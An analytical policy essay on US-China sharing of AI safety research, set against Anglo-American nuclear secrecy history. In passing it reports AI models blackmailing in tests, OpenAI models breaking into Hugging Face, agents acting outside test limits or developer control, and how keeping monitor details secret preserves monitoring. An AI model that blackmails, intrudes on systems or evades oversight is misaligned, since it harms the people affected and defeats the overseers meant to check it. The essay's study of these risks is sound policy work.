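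The researchers first wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained a model on examples in which the AI behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1 percent with a much larger set of about 85 million tokens (pieces of words). They then got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of quite different material, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, which suggests it had learned more than how to pass one test.

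In a separate experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent.

The method gets a fairly low rating because its reported gains are in conduct rather than general ability. The rating would be lower if a developer could not use the same technique for other ends. Anthropic had a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit the company's principles, and this step produced most of the improvement. Without it, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. Another developer could substitute different principles, such as loyalty to a ruling party or willingness to help in a war. A model that behaves consistently is also easier to use, for armies as well as banks.

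Anthropic has published the method anyway, and Kutasov and colleagues hope that other companies will use it. Any Chinese developer can read it, so the two governments would transfer nothing by discussing it. The method may not work as well elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that details they did not record may matter, and that other developers' models may respond differently. They tested it mainly on small and medium-sized models, and do not think it would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. A rival that wanted the full benefit might need advice from people who had done the work, who also know much else about how Anthropic trains models.

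### Counting computation

A way to verify computing use would let two countries check whether either was training a larger model than agreed. Chips might record the calculations they perform, and an inspector could compare the total with what the developer declared. Knowing how to count calculations does not help anyone build a better model, so Bucknall and colleagues think research on this kind of verification probably has no bearing on frontier capabilities.

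The difficulties are in the hardware. Engineers may need to know a good deal about a chip's design to put a recorder in it, and they have to make the recorder hard to tamper with. Bucknall and colleagues mention designs that would work with any chip a developer uses, and spot checks of chip shipments as a backup. A country would also worry that a foreign recorder could switch its chips off, much as Pakistan worried about American locks.

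The record itself could reveal too much if it were detailed enough to show when a developer changed its methods and how long each experiment ran. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) therefore considers it a central research problem to show whether a country is complying while revealing as little else as possible. Often, the best answer to an inspector's question would be just yes or no. Engineers have only begun to develop this technology, which may make it easier to share. Neither country has a finished system to protect, so the two could design one together.

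### What would count as a PAL for AI?

RAND argues that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest, as it did with the nuclear locks called permissive action links (PALs). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that Ding's findings bear on whether proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI" are feasible. The early PAL was useful to both superpowers, simple enough to explain in a speech, and only loosely connected to the weapon it protected. An AI technique would need the same three qualities to be as easy to share.

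A switch that lets people outside an AI project stop its computers is an obvious candidate, but any competent developer could already build one. It is easy to explain and works whatever model the computers are running, though it would be of little use against a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

The closest thing to a lock is modular pretraining, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2026. They train a language model so that knowledge with dangerous uses, such as some biology, stays in separate modules that the operator can switch on or off. A company could then offer the full model to approved laboratories and a safer version to everyone else. This would be useful to both countries, but it is part of the model from the start of training, which makes it more like the later PALs than the first ones. To explain how to do it well, Anthropic would have to reveal something about how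 it trains models.

Standards for protecting model weights may be better candidates for sharing. Neither the American nor the Chinese government wants criminals or terrorists to steal a powerful model. Countries already agree on international standards for cryptographic equipment while building their own versions, and Bucknall and colleagues think countries could do the same for AI weights if they shared only general designs. Good encryption stays secure even when an enemy knows the method, as long as the key is secret. But better security would also keep out spies, and American and Chinese intelligence agencies might each prefer the other country's weights to be easy to steal.

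Some of the best candidates may be lessons simple enough for an official to put in a speech. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model directly on a safety test can make it pass without making it much safer elsewhere, and that explaining why an action is right works better than only showing the action. Warning the other side that a popular method does not work would save it from relying on that method, and would give away less than instructions for one that works.

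Governments can also agree on a simple rule without sharing any technology. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both countries benefit from this, and neither had to describe its AI or its weapons. However, no technical mechanism enforces the promise, and neither country can easily check that the other is keeping it.

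### The case that few such techniques exist

One objection to sharing AI safety research is that a model's safety often can't be separated from its capabilities. Engineers could add an early permissive action link (PAL) to a finished bomb, but a model's good behaviour comes from its training, and the weights that make it refuse to help a poisoner are mixed up with the weights that make it useful to a chemist. This is a strong objection to sharing training methods, but a weaker one to sharing incident reports, chip records or security standards, which don't depend on what is inside the model.

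Sharing a technique that is hard to explain properly means revealing more, while sharing a simple one achieves little because the rival has probably thought of it or can read about it. The American speech about PALs may have had the same weakness. Telling a rival something it could have worked out may still save time, though, which matters if the rival is about to release a dangerous model.

Some safety techniques also stop working when other people understand them. A company that monitors its models for signs of theft or misuse could easily share the idea of monitoring, but it would not want a foreign intelligence service to know exactly what the monitors look for. Those details make the monitoring effective, and the company would most want to hide them.

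Officials also cannot rely on a permanent list of research that is safe to share. *Safetywashing* found that some older tests of whether models resist misleading inputs had become hard to distinguish from tests of general ability, though they may once have measured something separate. A technique that looks harmless today could be useful for the next generation of models.

The main reply to the sceptics is that some capability transfer may be worth accepting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligent system, and that even one country's research alone could make everyone's practices safer. If a Chinese model escaped human control, it would endanger Americans along with everyone else. The United States therefore has a reason to share a method that also makes Chinese models slightly better,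 but only if the method would make such an escape noticeably less likely. Officials who think that loss of control is unlikely, or that the method would do little to prevent it, would have no reason to accept the transfer.

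## Could AI rivals rely on reciprocity?

An official who proposed sending China a safety finding would soon have to explain what the United States would get in return. Britain and the United States answered that question in four ways between 1940 and 1958, and some would suit rivals better than others.

### Four ways to get something back

In 1940, the Tizard mission gave the magnetron to the United States without first asking for anything in return. Britain could do this because it lacked the factories to make full use of the device, and because the Americans were not going to use it against Britain. Wartime generosity to the Soviet Union brought little in return, so a gift to a rival has to be worth making even if the rival gives nothing back.

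AI developers already make gifts of this kind by publishing their work. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to defend the platform with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. The Chinese developer had released its model to win users, much as Britain had shared its radar partly to get it manufactured. But because such gifts go to everyone, no particular government owes the giver anything in return.

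Item-for-item exchange failed when Britain offered its submarine detector in the hope of getting an American bombsight, partly because neither government could value a secret it had not seen. Exchange works better when both sides give the same thing. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one of the other's nuclear tests, and both knew beforehand what kind of information they would get. AI rivals could similarly swap incident warnings or results from a common test. Research findings are harder to swap because describing a finding often reveals it.

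In 1948 Britain let the Americans have uranium ore in return for information, then found the information disappointing. For such a trade to work, each side must have something the other needs, and neither should have to deliver everything first.

The United States and China have things to trade. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reported that China would address American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals. Looser controls on AI chips were among President Xi Jinping's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. But chips are a source of capability. If the United States traded advanced chips for Chinese safety findings, the chips would probably transfer far more capability than the findings could.

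The 1958 agreement was an exchange between near-equals, and Congress required a partner to have made substantial progress of its own. The AI rivals are well placed on this count. China is only slightly behind the United States at the cutting edge, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), and anyone can test the models its companies release. American officials should therefore be less surprised by Chinese skill than they were by British skill in August 1958. But Congress also required a shared defence arrangement, and a small gain matters more between rivals who are nearly level because it could put the other side ahead.

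### When giving pays by itself

A government does not need anything back if the gift itself protects it. One-sided sharing makes sense when the expected harm it avoids for the sharer is greater than the expected cost of the rival's capability gain:

*a* × *d* × *H* > *q* × *K*

On the left, *a* is the chance that the rival adopts the finding, *d* is how much adoption would lower the chance of an accident, and *H* is the damage an accident would do to the sharer. On the right, *q* is the chance that the finding makes the rival more capable, and *K* is how much that would harm the sharer.

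Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a serious accident with a Chinese model would do $1 trillion of damage to the United States. An American laboratory has a finding that would lower the chance of such an accident from 1 percent to 0.8 percent if Chinese developers adopted it, and there is a 50 percent chance that they would. The expected damage avoided is 0.5 × 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion.

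Suppose a capability gain for China would cost the United States $5 billion. A warning that a popular safety test misses a certain fault might have a 10 percent chance of helping China build stronger models. The expected cost is $0.5 billion, and the United States should send the warning even if China never sends anything back. A training method might have a 50 percent chance of helping China, which raises the expected cost to $2.5 billion, so the United States should not share it.

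Nobody can measure most of these quantities, and the decision to share can depend on them. An official who thinks the warning would prevent a tenth as much harm would put the benefit at $0.1 billion and refuse to send it. So two people who agree about China and the finding can still disagree about sharing it if they differ on how dangerous AI is. The benefit could even be negative if the finding gave Chinese developers the confidence to release a risky model sooner.

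The chance that a rival would make a discovery anyway is a weaker argument for sharing it than it sounds, though people often use it. If there is an 80 percent chance that Chinese researchers would soon find the same thing, the expected harm and the expected benefit of telling them both fall to a fifth, so the balance between the two stays the same.

### What repetition changes

The training method fails the one-sided test by $1.5 billion. But suppose China also has a finding, worth $3 billion to the United States, and the same figures apply to China. The table shows what the United States would gain or lose in each case, in billions of dollars.

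| | China shares | China withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The United States shares | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| The United States withholds | +3 | 0 |

Whatever China does, the United States is $1.5 billion better off if it withholds. China is in the same position, so neither shares, although both would gain if both shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result can change if the two countries expect to exchange findings repeatedly and each will stop sharing for good once the other withholds. A country that withholds then gains $3 billion once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps sharing gains $1.5 billion in every round. Sharing is the better choice if the chance of another round is at least the net cost of giving divided by the value of receiving, which here is $1.5 billion divided by $3 billion, or 50 percent.

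This assumes that each country can tell when the other is withholding, which is hard with AI research because a laboratory that reports nothing may have found nothing. If the Americans noticed only one in five times that China withheld, China would have a reason to keep sharing only if the chance of another round was at least 83 percent. If they noticed one in ten, the chance would have to be at least 91 percent.

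A country could also make the opposite mistake and take its rival's honest silence for cheating. If this happened once in every ten rounds, the rule of stopping for good would end the exchange after ten rounds on average. A more forgiving rule would keep the exchange going longer but would also let a cheat get away with more. Something similar happened in early 1943, when Britain and the United States each cut back atomic sharing in response to the other.

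Incident reports are somewhat easier to check than research. When a model breaks into another organisation's computers, the victim may well announce it. An incident that stays inside a laboratory is much easier to conceal, and Macmillan's treatment of the Windscale fire shows why a government might want to hide it.

Repeated exchange encourages reciprocity only if both sides expect it to last. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* quotes a post by President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believed this literally and expected a winner soon would have little reason to give up an advantage now for the sake of later exchanges.

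### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments described the May summit differently. The White House listed aircraft, beef, poultry and minerals but did not mention AI. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement confirmed earlier remarks by U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

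China and the United States also wanted different things from an earlier AI dialogue under President Biden. China saw it largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both governments could get what they wanted from such a meeting without either learning anything about AI safety.

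On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue and placed it within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade consultations are a weak foundation for an exchange that needs to last. The current trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks.

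Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. Trump posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). His government still agreed with China on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

Each government published its own version of the agreement. Both promised another exchange, but the American text has "SI" and "by November" where the Chinese text has "AI" and "in November" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). These differences are small. More seriously, the White House did not define what counts as an incident, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what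 each country would have to tell the other.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent called for a US-China relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he warned against "illusions" about their differences.

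Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed on one thing, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The promise is broader than the one the two countries' presidents made about nuclear weapons in 2024 and just as hard to check.

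| Measure | What the governments announced | What is known to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Agreed in May and again in September | One session, in New York in September |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | By 17 November, no public word on who would staff it |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent expected it on 10 November | Not among the results he described after Shenzhen |
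| Human involvement in major military operations | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | No means of checking |

So far the United States and China have mostly agreed to talk, and neither is known to have shared anything that the other would have to match. The first real test of reciprocity will come when one of them has an incident it would rather keep quiet. Both have already had incidents that they could have warned each other about. According to the German Marshall Fund, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot all acted outside the limits of their tests during the summer.

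Each government also needs someone who can deliver what it promises. In the United States, at least nine agencies and offices help oversee advanced AI, but none is clearly responsible for testing models or for diplomacy about their risks. China has a similar problem, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Quebec Agreement at least named a committee to carry it out.

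### Chips and copying

The two governments accused each other of bad faith even while they were arranging to cooperate. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, but China called the charge "groundless", as Lim and Kok report. China has also accused the United States of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

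If the American charge is true, China has less reason to trade, because it can take what it wants without offering anything in return. Good spies weakened the Soviet Union's reasons to trade during the war in the same way. But distillation mainly copies what a model can do. It would not reveal what a company found in its private safety tests or how an accident happened, so China might still want to exchange that information.

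On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Chip controls have a mixed effect on the sharing condition. They make most findings safer to share, because a rival with fewer chips can do less with them. The exception is a finding that saves computing power, which becomes more valuable to the rival. An American can therefore support both chip controls and safety exchange without contradiction, as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did in an essay in September. He wanted to slow China's progress and also thought that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation.

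Chinese officials and commentators saw this differently. The foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Pakistan's foreign minister raised a similar objection more politely at the UN Security Council, warning that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

This suspicion makes reciprocity harder even for harmless information. If Chinese officials think safety is an excuse for holding their country back, they will value an American safety finding less. They will also hesitate to report an accident, because Washington could use it to argue for tighter controls. The controls may not give the United States much to bargain with. Bessent noted that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could still buy under licence, and Chinese commentators believe that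 more restrictions will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times.

### Are the talks worth having?

The best argument for the incident channel is that it does not require trust. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the channel only requires both countries to accept that they share vulnerabilities. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, have warned that if a malfunctioning model attacked a foreign network, the victim could mistake the attack for a deliberate one. An early call could prevent a dangerous response even if the caller revealed no technical information.

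Some Americans value the talks for what they might learn. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the U.S. embassy in Beijing, who argued that talking shows Americans where Chinese AI is going. But she also mentioned learning about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, which gives Chinese officials a reason to stay quiet. Still, the Chinese knowingly tolerated a similar double purpose when Americans visited their nuclear sites in 1990.

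Sceptics can point to 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks an alert system could easily be set up but doubts whether the two countries would use it effectively. He also expects companies on both sides to keep seeking an advantage. The companies run the models and would usually be the first to know about an accident, so a channel between governments would depend on what the companies report.

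Another objection is that modest talks could grow into something bigger. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supports dialogue but has written that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That worry would be reasonable for a treaty with inspectors, but it is much less convincing for a telephone line, because either government can stop answering.

The channel is easier to justify than a broad exchange of safety research because a short warning can pass the one-sided test. If an American warning stops a Chinese model from doing the same damage, Americans may benefit even if China never sends a warning back. The main danger is that officials might take silence on the channel to mean that nothing had gone wrong, when the other side could just as easily be hiding something.

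Exchanging testing practices depends more on China giving something useful back. Even so, bargaining over each item might be a mistake. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical experts and warns against negotiating mutual concessions. Chinese specialists have made similar proposals. One of them, quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue*, considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and would start with safety evaluation, shared terminology and incident communication. This is close to how the British and American scientific offices worked in 1941, when their people met often and did not keep strict accounts of what each side gave.

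### Rival companies

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct exchange in the summer of 2025, when each ran safety tests it had developed for its own models on the other's. Each gave the other access to models already on sale, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were too willing to help with misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

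This item-for-item exchange suited rivals because both companies gave the same thing, and each could see at once whether the other had done its part. It transferred little capability, since the models were already public. Each company also received an examination by capable people with no stake in its products, a kind of scrutiny it could not easily produce itself.

The exchange also continued despite a commercial dispute. At about the same time, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. The companies could separate safety from competition partly because they work under the same laws and neither suspected the other of serving a hostile government.

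Since then the heads of both companies have called for wider cooperation. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents, and Amodei proposed building up to a global alert system. Amodei would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways for governments to check each other's promises.

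Testing between American and Chinese companies would be less balanced. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in China, while many Chinese models are free to download. An American company can already test those without asking, so a Chinese partner would have less access to offer in return. Its testers could still examine the American models afresh and might find faults in them, as British reviewers did in American warheads after 1958. To benefit, the American company would have to let a competitor look for weaknesses in its models and trust that competitor to report them all.

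## Can secrecy rules let safety findings through and hold capabilities back?

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, a few people at each company could decide what to show the other. Two governments would need a rule that many officials and researchers could apply consistently. The nuclear history contains five ways of separating what can be shared from what must stay secret, and each has a possible AI version.

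| Rule | Who decides | What passes | How it fails | AI version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By field | The governments, when they sign | Everything in an open field | Open fields produce sensitive results | Share testing methods, withhold training methods |
| By immediate use | The supplier | What the recipient can use now | The recipient learns nothing about work it has not begun | Send a fix only to a developer that is building the affected kind of model |
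| By existing progress | The supplier, after judging the recipient | Help with what the recipient can nearly do already | The strongest rival qualifies first | Discuss a risk only with developers whose models are good enough to pose it |
| Yes or no | Whoever holds the secret, or an expert who has seen it | One answer at a time | Answers add up, and a true one can mislead | Confirm that a model passed a test without giving its score |
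| By agreed list | A committee, in advance | Whatever the list names as open | The list goes out of date | Keep a common guide to what laboratories may publish |

Secrecy rules that divide research by field are the easiest to administer, but a project can start in a harmless field and end in a sensitive one. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission had a sensible answer to this problem in 1952. It let some outside research begin openly even though the work might eventually produce Restricted Data, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*. A project to make AI models more honest could also start openly, and stop for a review if its methods began to raise the models' general ability.

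Conant's wartime test of immediate use would be awkward to apply between AI rivals, because a developer would have to describe its unreleased models to show that it could use a finding. Many developers would lose more from that disclosure than they would gain from the finding.

The United States, Britain and Canada were already using existing progress to decide what to share before Congress put a version of that practice into law in 1958. In 1948 David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said the three wartime partners were cooperating in limited areas where two or more of them had been working separately "along the same lines". The newspaper report, *Britain, Canada, U.S. Share Atomic Secrets*, adds that this did not include weapons. In AI, anyone can estimate a rival's progress from its public models, but the estimate will usually be too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating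 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's reminder that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell.

Yes-or-no answers, like the negative guidance that American scientists gave the French, depend on who chooses the question.

Researchers in the United States who work with foreign partners may already have to consult the Commerce Control List, which names items, such as encryption software, that need export checks. Bucknall and colleagues find that few tools of this kind consider the technical details of a particular field. By contrast, the list that Britain, Canada and the United States kept for atomic energy consisted entirely of technical details.

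### A common guide to what could be published

The guide grew out of a book. In 1945 General Groves had two scientists, Richard Tolman and Henry Smyth, write rules for a public account of the bomb project. A fact had to pass three tests to go in:

- It was important for understanding the project, or of real scientific interest.
- Competent scientists already knew it, or could guess it from what they knew.
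- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a group of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a college laboratory within a year.

The book came out on 11 August, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki. James Chadwick had approved it for Britain.

In November Groves asked Tolman for a general policy. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, who included Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that hiding science could protect the country for long. They thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that over perhaps twenty years such control would weaken the United States "disastrously". They sorted the project's subjects into those to release at once, those to consider releasing and those to keep secret. Groves's staff turned this into the first declassification guide, dated 30 March 1946.

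Before an author could publish a report, the laboratory director compared it with the guide and checked that publication would not harm the government's patents. A reviewer who knew the field then read it independently. If the two disagreed, a senior reviewer decided. If they agreed, the report went to the declassification office at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for a final decision. Each reviewer got only the relevant part of the guide, because a complete list of secrets would have given a picture of the whole project.

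The Army at first refused to release anything the guide did not specifically name as open. Several scientists objected that the guide was meant only to give broad direction, and the Army agreed to let reviewers use their judgment. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of them.

The 1946 Act blocked exchange with Britain but still let the Commission release information that it judged safe to publish. Publishing was not an exchange with Britain, so the three wartime partners could still discuss what to publish. They had good reason to, because they held many of the same wartime secrets and any one of them could reveal a shared secret by publishing it.

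The Americans sent their guide to Britain and Canada, which adopted it. Representatives of the three countries first met to discuss it in November 1947, a month before the talks on uranium ore, and the Commission issued a revised version on 15 March 1948. The representatives then met about once a year. The news about Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 greatly reduced the exchange of technical information, but the declassification meetings continued. The sixth took place in April 1953 and the tenth in Ottawa in July 1974.

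Physics Today's *Low Power Reactors* (1952) describes the guide as a way to decide which jointly held information the three governments would publish and which they would keep secret. Under a 1950 arrangement on military information, found in the US State Department's records, Britain and the United States each kept the right to tell other countries about their own work but needed consent to pass on joint work.

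The three governments declassified subjects gradually. In April 1952 they released information about low-power reactors, which would help train engineers, but kept information about the large plutonium-producing reactors secret, as Time reported. In December 1956 they released much more about civilian power reactors. Britain and the United States announced in August 1957 that they would declassify all their research on controlled fusion, an attempt to generate electricity from the reaction in a hydrogen bomb. They had been sharing this work with each other since 1956, according to *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies*, and could now discuss it with other countries.

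The guide gave little help to British engineers who wanted American know-how. Soviet engineers received everything the British received through it, and plant designs stayed secret. The guide was useful because it prevented accidental disclosures and kept experts from three governments in regular contact when the law allowed them little else.

Declassification also became less safe as reviewers released more information. By January 1960 the Americans had declassified nearly all the technology for isolating and handling plutonium so that the power industry could use it. As Quist points out, a country could use the same technology to separate plutonium for weapons.

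China and the United States could adopt a common guide on what laboratories may publish without exchanging any research. For example, both could keep their laboratories from publishing expert corrections to a model's answers about biological weapons and encourage them to publish ways of finding faults in models. Neither government wants terrorists to get the corrections, whichever country's laboratory wrote them.

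The United States and China would have difficulty writing the list. Britain, Canada and the United States knew which secrets they shared because they had discovered them together. But an American official who proposed keeping a certain training method secret would be telling the Chinese that the method existed and worked. The two governments could therefore list broad subjects, or dangers that are already public, but probably not their best secrets.

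Secrecy rules for AI would also need a different test for release from the one the Commission used in 1950, which was whether publishing something would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's. A safety finding can be worth releasing even if the rival benefits more, because making the rival safer also benefits the side that releases it.

### Is the line harder to draw in AI?

All these rules face Conant's 1942 objection that research and development are hard to separate. The Quebec Agreement partly avoided this problem by restricting information about large plants, which are physical objects that officials can identify.

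AI's large data centres are a poorer place to draw the line. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) argues that computing power has many more civilian uses than bomb material does. The path from discovery to use is also shorter than it was for the bomb. An engineer who learns a better training method can try it in the next training run, on computers the company already owns.

AI models change much faster than atomic technology did, which makes this problem worse. The atomic partners could meet once a year because a subject that was harmless one spring was usually still harmless the next. An AI guide would need more frequent revision.

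However, the atomic reviewers could get most research published without settling every hard case. In 1948 the Commission began letting laboratory directors release papers themselves in approved fields where secrets were unlikely to turn up. In 1949 more than half of its laboratories' published papers came out this way, without a formal declassification review. AI researchers can also measure what a model can do with and without a new method, whereas the physicists of the 1940s could not test whether a paper would help someone build a bomb. Such a comparison would miss uses that nobody had thought to test, but it is a better guide than a paper's title.

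Conant later favoured much wider sharing. In September 1944 he and Bush urged Stimson to consider an international "free interchange of scientific information", according to Turchetti (2020), in *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*. The boundary between research and development was no clearer than in 1942, but the purpose of sharing was now to reduce the danger of atomic weapons after the war. It therefore mattered less if some useful knowledge crossed that boundary.

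Conant's problem therefore seems worse for AI training methods, because learning a technique and using it are almost the same step. It is probably no worse for incident warnings or test results.

### What Anthropic let METR publish

Such a line had a practical trial in the autumn of 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, spent more than eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work.

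Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done this, and whether METR's own findings depended on the missing material. The assessment disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it was trying to let a finding about risk through while holding capabilities back.

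A reader could still learn METR's estimates of Anthropic's progress. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it found a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 plausible. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

METR could also publish one set of measurements behind the estimate, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly where the gaps were.

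They could not check how METR got from the evidence to the conclusion. METR saw nothing that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz regrets. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw it might have reached a different number. The public mostly heard one number, and AP (2026) summarised the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

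METR's access also exposed a weakness of yes-or-no answers. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up of research from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read gave a central estimate only slightly under two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the real figure was higher. From one indicator in the private version, METR calculated 1.97. The answer to whether research has doubled in speed is "no" at both 1.1 and 1.97, although the two figures would call for very different precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

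Rival developers also learned from METR's conclusion. Quist counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic information, presumably because it showed everyone that a uranium bomb would work. On a much smaller scale, METR's conclusion showed Chinese laboratories that using AI to do AI research is worthwhile and that a leading company had not yet run into an obvious limit. That is useful, but much less so than the redacted details of how Anthropic did it.

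The subject of an assessment seems to affect how much a company hides. Earlier in the year, METR had studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Two assessments are not many, but they suggest that companies can publish evidence about misbehaviour more easily than evidence about the speed of research. Secrecy rules that separate research by field might therefore let through a fair amount of safety research.

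Whoever controls the redactions can also use them to avoid embarrassment. In 1947 and 1948, Atomic Energy Commission officials kept documents about human radiation experiments secret, citing reasons that included public opinion, possible lawsuits and "administrative embarrassment". METR's right to reveal that redactions existed, and whether they mattered, gives some protection, but only if the evaluator has seen the hidden material and is willing to object.

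### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

Companies already use trusted third parties to examine evidence and publish a conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic instead gave a team from METR, acting as the trusted third party, access similar to an employee's.

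The hard part for China and the United States would be finding a third party that both trusted. Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on an American nonprofit, and an American company would be unlikely to give Chinese evaluators free access to its offices. Evaluators also remember what they see, and a dishonest developer could show them only selected evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read both the redacted and unredacted drafts, but METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

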